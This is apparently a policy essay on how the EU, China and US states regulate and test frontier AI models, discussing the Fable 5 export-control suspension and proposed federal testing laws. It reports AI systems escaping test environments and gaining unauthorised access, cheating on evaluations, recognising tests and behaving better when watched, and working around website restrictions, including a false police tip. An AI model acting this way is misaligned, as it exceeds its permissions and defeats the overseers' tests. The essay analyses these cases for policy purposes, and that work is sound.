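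Signing the Code is voluntary, and most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Developers that have not signed must find another way to show that they meet the Act's duties.

### How far the AI Office can go

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's testing and safeguards with the company. If these are not enough, the European Commission has three formal powers, which Christoph describes as designed to escalate. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, but only if that information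 is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer fix problems or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect shortly before the powers did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that could watch the tests might learn how to pass the next ones.

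When the Commission judges whether the outside experts it appoints are independent, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a frontier model before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, it needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and of a prima facie breach of the Act.

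Suppose the AI Office learns that a developer will launch a model in ten days without having evaluated whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. That looks like a breach, and the Commission could probably order the company to wait. It would have a harder case against a developer that had done all the required assessments but reached a conclusion the Office thought too optimistic. The Office also has to learn of the problem early enough to act before launch, and the Code does not give it a fixed period to study a model before then.

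A developer might challenge the Commission's power to keep a product off the market. Article 93 provides for requests, and the implementing regulation is based on two provisions about arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. A company could argue that rules of procedure cannot create such a power. The Commission could answer that fines imposed months later do not protect against urgent harm. I would not expect a developer to bring this challenge lightly, but the legal basis for the system's strongest measure is weak.

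### What it has done since August 2026

On 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their evaluation and safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

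In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests followed two incidents in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests disclosed in October were among those sent in August.

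Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is also unclear whether the Act covers internal use, since many of its duties are tied to placing a model on the market. If the Act does not cover these cases, the AI Office will have extensive powers over a model after release but much weaker ones before it.

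Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. The Commission does not appear to have used its powers to evaluate or restrict a model so far.

### Filing and assessment in China

China comes closer to requiring official clearance. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can run an unreleased model internally without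 filing.

The provider does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical pass marks:

- **Training data, checked by people:** at least 96 percent of 4,000 or more randomly chosen items must be acceptable.
- **Training data, checked by software:** at least 98 percent of a sample must be acceptable, and the sample must contain at least a tenth of the data.
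- **Answers:** at least 90 percent of the answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- **Questions to refuse:** the service must refuse at least 95 percent of 300 or more questions that it should not answer.
- **Questions to answer:** it may refuse no more than 5 percent of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

The last rule prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. Under the rule on answers, a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. But the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

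The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. Most concern the content a service produces, so a high score is weak evidence about whether the underlying model could carry out a cyberattack. The test also serves political censorship, which is a good reason for other countries not to copy its contents. Its format is more useful, because a company knows in advance how many questions it will face and what score it needs.

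The provider sends its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and officials there run their own tests before the national regulator completes the filing. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the process took months. Companies therefore cannot learn everything they need to know from the published pass marks.

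The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed the process (302 by the end of 2024) but not their test results. The process is formally a filing, not a licence, but a provider cannot lawfully open a covered service without it, so officials can keep a service off the market by declining to complete the filing.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois instead require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four duties in each state's law: write a safety framework, assess a model's dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and publish the framework, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

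California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

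California does not test the model or approve the report. A developer can publish the report and release the model on the same day. The law requires companies to keep their own promises, which has the awkward side effect of exposing those that promise more to greater legal risk. Publication partly offsets the incentive to promise little, since customers and journalists can compare the frameworks and ask why one company's is so thin.

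New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows a similar model to California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws let developers decide whether to have outside audits. The first version of New York's bill required third-party review, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

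Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework and undergo an outside audit. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test, which readers of the company's own report might never learn. But a company can pass an audit against its own framework even if that framework is weak, and the audit requirement does not give the state power to approve releases.

All three laws deal with catastrophes. The American bills that CSIS compares set thresholds of more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, and cover risks such as weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. These rules would not apply to a hiring tool that disadvantages women.

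*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes a related case for SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. This approach is a reasonable way to learn what later laws should require. It offers less protection against a developer about to release a dangerous model, because the state may not learn of the danger before the public does.

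The laws may not last in their present form. The federal government has opposed state regulation of AI, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

### The duties compared

| Rule | Who tests | Against what | Who sees the result | Can an authority refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most listed high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Provider | The Act's requirements, with limits the provider sets | Authorities on request; buyers get performance figures | No, but it can act after release |
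| EU, systems that need a notified body, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider, then notified body | The Act's requirements and any product law | Notified body; authorities on request | Yes, the notified body can withhold a certificate |
| EU, models with systemic risk, enforceable since August 2026 | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The Act, usually through the Code of Practice | AI Office | Only in urgent cases with an apparent breach |
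| China, public generative AI services, since August 2023 | Provider, then officials | National standard and officials' own questions | Regulator | Yes, in practice |
| California, since January 2026, and New York, from January 2027 | Developer | Its own published framework | Public, with sensitive parts removed | No |
| Illinois, enacted in 2026 | Developer, with a compulsory outside audit | Its own published framework | Public sees the framework | No |

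## Designing a compulsory government test: trigger, deadline and power to stop release

No federal law in the United States requires a government body to examine a frontier model before release. To write one, a legislature would have to decide which models to test, how long the testers get and what happens after a bad result. In June 2026 the US government used an export law to take two models off the market without having settled any of these questions.

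### How the government suspended Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Fable had therefore already undergone voluntary government testing.

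Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The findings reached the government. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand account, reports that officials consulted the National Security Agency, felt they had "proof" and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In the same account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it.

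The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It banned foreign users inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

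Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension protected almost nobody. But the technical account comes from Anthropic, and without the government's analysis, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

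Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

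The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's own list of these commitments includes earlier government access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with the evaluators, and computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Lutnick said the work had ensured that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not learn from that remark what their own models would have to do to stay on sale.

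### A law written for exports

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never before used one to withdraw a chatbot from public use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential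 to national security.

Both provisions apply only if using the model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a copy of the weights would probably qualify. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights, architecture or code. Under the department's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

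The department's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If answers can carry a model's abilities abroad, access to the model looks more like an export. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat handing over the finished program as a deemed export.

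Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Even if the order was lawful, export control was the wrong tool. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. It stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as serial numbers on shipped goods, which software lacks.

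Anthropic obeyed, but said that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

### Who has proposed what

Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic (2026) had proposed such a statute. It would require large developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator, and the proposal includes several ways an agency could block a model. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse their release.

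OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but without the power to stop a release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed it anyway.

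Both companies have a stake in the result. OpenAI's design would spare it long delays and a government veto. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, so that it has one set of rules to follow. It argues elsewhere that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access, which is probably true of testing but is a weaker reason to cancel the states' reporting rules. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, so strict rules would burden it less than a rival that has spent less on safety. Anthropic would also keep state law in force unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own proposal. These interests are a reason to look closely at the details each company leaves vague, though they don't make either company wrong.

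The proposals may soon matter more. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. Democrats would still have to deal with a White House that has resisted regulation.

### Which models to test

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an agency can check it without testing the model. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, which is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

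Compute is a rough guide to danger, though. A company might spend 2 × 10^25 operations on a model that only translates between languages, and then have to test whether it could help with biological weapons. Missing a dangerous model is the more worrying error. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as today's 10^25 model would need about 3.3 × 10^24 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. It would be just as dangerous, but the rule would not cover it in either year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

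A trigger based on company size protects universities and start-ups from rules they could not afford to follow. Anthropic would combine it with a compute threshold, so that the duties fall only on developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. On its own, a size rule would catch a bank that spends $1 billion on software for detecting fraud. The combined rule would exempt the bank, but it would also exempt a laboratory with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending, even if that laboratory trained a model far above 10^25 operations and published the weights.

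OpenAI's plan refers only to "the most capable" models and leaves Congress to set the threshold. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) compares the plan's tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. Whether this burden is fair depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither.

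Measured capability is a trigger closer to what the government cares about, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short screening test can solve this. For example, a developer might run 100 standard hacking exercises in a day, and only a model that solved more than 50 would go on to the full evaluation.

But the screening has to cover the right dangers. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was weak at hacking but strong in virology. Both companies also want tests for loss of control and for AI that speeds up AI research, but Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure either. A law that used either as a trigger today would leave developers unsure whether they were covered.

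The last kind of trigger is a material change to a model that is already out. Developers update their models constantly, and a full evaluation of every update would overwhelm any agency. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluation but doesn't suggest any. Anthropic's rule on when a developer must publish a system card is more specific. It requires one when a new model is materially more capable in a covered risk area than anything the developer has deployed before, or when the developer deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than it gave an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

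The second half of that rule is valuable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so a rule based only on capability would have treated them alike, even though one would help an attacker far more than the other.

A series of small updates could still add up to a large change without triggering a test. Suppose "materially" means ten percentage points on the hacking exercises, and a developer releases five updates that each add four. No update triggers a test, but the fifth version solves 20 more exercises in every 100 than the version the testers saw. The law should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation. The third update would then trigger a new one.

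No single trigger is good enough, but several used in sequence work reasonably well. A compute threshold can determine which models must take the screening test, and the results can determine which need the full evaluation. The agency should also be able to require testing of a model below the threshold if it publishes evidence that the model is dangerous, much as the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold. Company size is better used to decide who pays for the evaluation than who is exempt from it.

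All these triggers are tied to release, but much of the danger may come earlier, while a developer is using the model internally. OpenAI would cover internal use with periodic outside assessments. Anthropic would have developers publish a risk report every six months, which would also cover internal models if they are substantially riskier than the public ones.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This moves the trigger from the sale of a model to its first serious use. The essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in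 new essay*). A company that holds back on its own loses ground to rivals that don't, so Anthropic has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want the same limits for everyone.

### When the testers run out of time

A compulsory test needs a deadline, because without one an agency could block a model by never finishing. OpenAI's missed-deadline rule is the most generous to developers. If staffing, hardware or anything else keeps CAISI from finishing within the period set by statute, the developer may release the model "without penalty".

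OpenAI gives several reasons for this design. It wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing improved versions often and learning from how people use them. It thinks developers should remain responsible for their own releases. It also argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, and objects to "a single institutional gatekeeper". An equally strong reason, which OpenAI does not state, is that a company should not lose months of sales because Congress gave an agency too few staff.

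Khan objects that such a test is weakest when the agency is busiest. If five developers submit models in the same month, CAISI is most likely to miss its deadlines, and those models would be released unexamined. Developers would not have to plan this, because they tend to respond to each other's launches with their own. Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

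OpenAI's plan also leaves unclear when the duty would begin. It would apply only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and OpenAI does not propose a date or say who decides. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws at once and then wait years for the federal test to work, leaving developers with fewer duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has completed, say, its first ten compulsory evaluations on time.

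The opposite rule, under which nobody may release a model until the agency has finished testing it, is safer in any one case, but it gives officials a veto they never have to justify. An agency that disliked a company, or was merely cautious, could ask for one more test each month. The developer could not easily challenge the delay in court because the agency would not have made a decision.

An extension is the best of the three options, but the agency can miss the second deadline too. The default could instead depend on what the testers have found so far. If they find nothing serious in the first 30 days, the developer may release the model on day 31, even if some tests are incomplete. If they find a serious danger, the agency gets one 15-day extension, in which it must either clear the model or ask a court to stop its release.

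The law also has to define when the testing period starts. OpenAI proposes a "defined time period" but doesn't say when it would begin. If a 30-day period began when the developer registered a model, the developer could hand over the weights on day 20 and leave the testers ten days. The period should start when the testers have everything they need and pause whenever they are waiting for an answer from the developer.

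Anthropic's framework has no such deadline, because it does not make each release wait for an outside test. If the independent evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly, that counts as a violation by the developer, and the agency can act on it. This gives the developer a good reason to let the testers in early, whereas OpenAI's plan lets the developer release the model if the test is unfinished. Anthropic's rule would be unfair, however, if the evaluator were a government agency that had caused the delay itself.

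### What a bad result leads to

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend fixes, and the developer would decide whether to make them. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. The plan would also ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would put some pressure on developers but little on a company with no federal customers.

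Publishing the test results would itself put pressure on companies. A company that released a model after a government laboratory had called it dangerous would have trouble explaining itself to customers, insurers and, if something went wrong, a jury, so most companies would probably fix the fault. Khan accepts that this approach would be workable for most of what it covers, and that keeping a government censor out of the way is a legitimate aim. But somebody has to be able to stop a release when the risk is catastrophic, because damages paid after an epidemic cannot undo the deaths, and a company could not pay for harm on that scale anyway.

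Anthropic would let an agency act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

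These remedies are weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. In Anthropic's framework, the independent evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, published every six months, and the fourth ground concerns models "as deployed". An agency that followed this text closely would often be dealing with a model already in use. The ban on further models would protect the public from the next release more than from the current one. Congress would have to choose between the framework Amodei's company drafted and the stricter system he asks for in his essay, with mandatory third-party testing and a power to block deployment.

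Anthropic guards more carefully against abuse of the power, offering three protections that legislators can combine. They could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy instead of imposing it. They could limit the agency to the four listed grounds, with no right to act on its own view of the risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike, with a fast appeal for any developer that thinks it has failed to do so. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

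The suspension of Fable 5 would have gone differently under these protections. An equal-treatment rule would have required the Commerce Department to explain why Fable went off the market while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on it, even though GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities by Anthropic's account. A court would have asked for the evidence within days, and the department would have had to show more than one narrow jailbreak. If it had good evidence, it could have obtained an order that applied to everyone, including Americans, without relying on a doubtful reading of export law.

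But restricting the agency to the four listed grounds goes too far. Suppose intelligence officers learn that a foreign group has found a way to use a newly released model to attack water systems. If the developer's report and the independent evaluation both missed it, none of the grounds applies and the agency can do nothing. A better rule would let the agency present its own evidence, but only to a judge, in closed session if the evidence is secret. The judge would decide, and the agency would publish as much of the reasoning as it safely could.

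The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes a simpler approach and bans developers from deploying a model unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing. A developer that hands over its model and answers the department's questions has met that condition, whatever the tests show. This is a good way to make sure that testing happens, but it doesn't settle what to do about a frightening result. The bill leaves that for Congress to work out later with the department's help.

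### One model under each design

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue has trained a model using 4 × 10^25 operations. It plans to offer the model through its own website on 1 June and gives testers full access on 1 May. The testers are also testing two other companies' models. By 31 May they have finished the cyber tests and about half of the biology tests. They have found a prompt that gets the model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus in about one attempt in five. The company replies that this help is no better than what a textbook offers.

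Under OpenAI's plan, with a 30-day limit, the model goes on sale on 1 June because CAISI has not finished. The company may well fix the fault first, but nobody can make it do so. OpenAI does not make clear whether the company would have to publish the results of an unfinished evaluation, so customers might never hear about the virus. If CAISI had finished on time, the public could have read its warning and the company's reply, but the model could still have gone on sale the same day.

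Anthropic's framework would cover the company on both computing and revenue. The company tests the model itself and publishes a system card at release. If it honestly believes the textbook comparison is right, the card will report a low risk. The independent evaluator may disagree, but perhaps not until it reviews the next six-monthly report, in the autumn. The agency could then ask a court for fines or limits on the model. Under the proposal in Amodei's June essay, the government could block the model on 1 June if a third party had finished assessing it and found the risk unacceptable.

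The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not apply, because 4 × 10^25 is below its threshold of 10^26. Amodei's November outline would apply at an earlier stage. If the model was much stronger than its predecessor, the company would have had to wait two or three months before using it to build the next model, and the testers could have used that time.

With the conditional extension, the agency would tell the company on 31 May that the virus finding was serious enough to hold the release until 15 June. The company could spend those two weeks training a classifier to block the prompt. Anthropic and the government needed roughly that long to agree on a fix for Fable. If the fix worked, the model would go on sale about two weeks late. If the company refused to make a fix, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model gave real help beyond what a textbook offers.

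If the company plans to publish the weights instead of hosting the model, the judge should accept weaker evidence to justify a short delay, because no later order could undo a mistaken release.

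## What a test before release can and cannot show

A test shows what evaluators managed to get out of a model in the time they had. Someone with more time, better tools or a cleverer prompt may get more. In the virus example, the testers found a dangerous answer before launch day. If they had found nothing by 31 May, the company would probably have called its model safe, but the testers would have known only that their attempts had failed.

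A dangerous result is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. A flagged model has an 86 percent chance of being dangerous. For a model that passes, the chance falls only from 20 percent to 11 percent.

High scores on tests of dangerous skills can also mislead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a set of hacking tasks, with 475 runs for each model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five took banned shortcuts, in 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Some searched the web for the answers, which would make a model look better at hacking than it is. Evaluators can correct for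 this by reading the record of each run, but those records can't show them an ability that the model never used.

### Too little time

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, briefly evaluated Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve (METR, 2026). METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

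Three months later, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days, which is about twice as long. The extra time would help, but testers can use harder tasks only if somebody has already written them.

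Short access also limits how often testers can repeat an exercise. In one AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs. If AISI had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a 31 percent chance of missing this behaviour. Even 43 runs are too few to detect rarer behaviour reliably. Behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs would have about a 65 percent chance of not appearing in any of the 43, yet a model with millions of users would do it every day.

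### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of this ability to nearly matching American models within a few months.

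AI models may be starting to behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the results a poorer guide to how they behave otherwise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task with and without a statement that the task measured their behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the statement and 53 percent with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent without it and 7 percent with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an agency that ran an obvious test on Fable 5.2 would see about a fifth of the cheating that a less obvious test would reveal.

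A test also cannot always show whether a model behaved well because training had improved it or because it recognised the test, and only the first would be good news for users. When AISI repeated its evaluation with models newer than Mythos 5, the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct.

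Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 probably was not underperforming on purpose. The check works only as long as a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

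### Tools, instructions and retraining

Customers and attackers rarely use a model exactly as the testers did. For example, a tester who examined CAISI's two ChatGPT Agent flaws without trying agent hijacking would have reported a much smaller risk. In the Fable 5.2 comparison, adding one sentence cut the cheating rate by almost four-fifths.

Retraining can improve or worsen a model's test results. Anthropic trained a new classifier to repair Fable 5's safeguards, but someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training. Every result should include the version, tools, safeguards and number of attempts. Without these details, an agency cannot tell whether a later product is close enough to the one it tested for the result to apply, and two agencies may seem to disagree when they have tested different things.

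### Dangers without an agreed measure

Testers can count how many hacking exercises a model solves. They have no comparable measure for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, or for AI that automates AI research. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how evaluators assess these risks without one.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own later tests of the model.

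By August, the set tasks had also become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

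METR had seen a great deal of private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. If neither the developer nor a well-informed outsider can say with confidence whether a model has crossed a line, a regulator would struggle to prove to a judge that it has.

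Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is just as hard to rule out. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

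The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so fuller access might have changed their minds in either direction. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, that reassurance weakens with each more capable successor. Doubt about the methods then matters more, because Anthropic might not notice that the risk had risen.

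### Keeping the test contained

A test can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude had done on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local government agencies. The company sorts the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
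- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own browsing tool

In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

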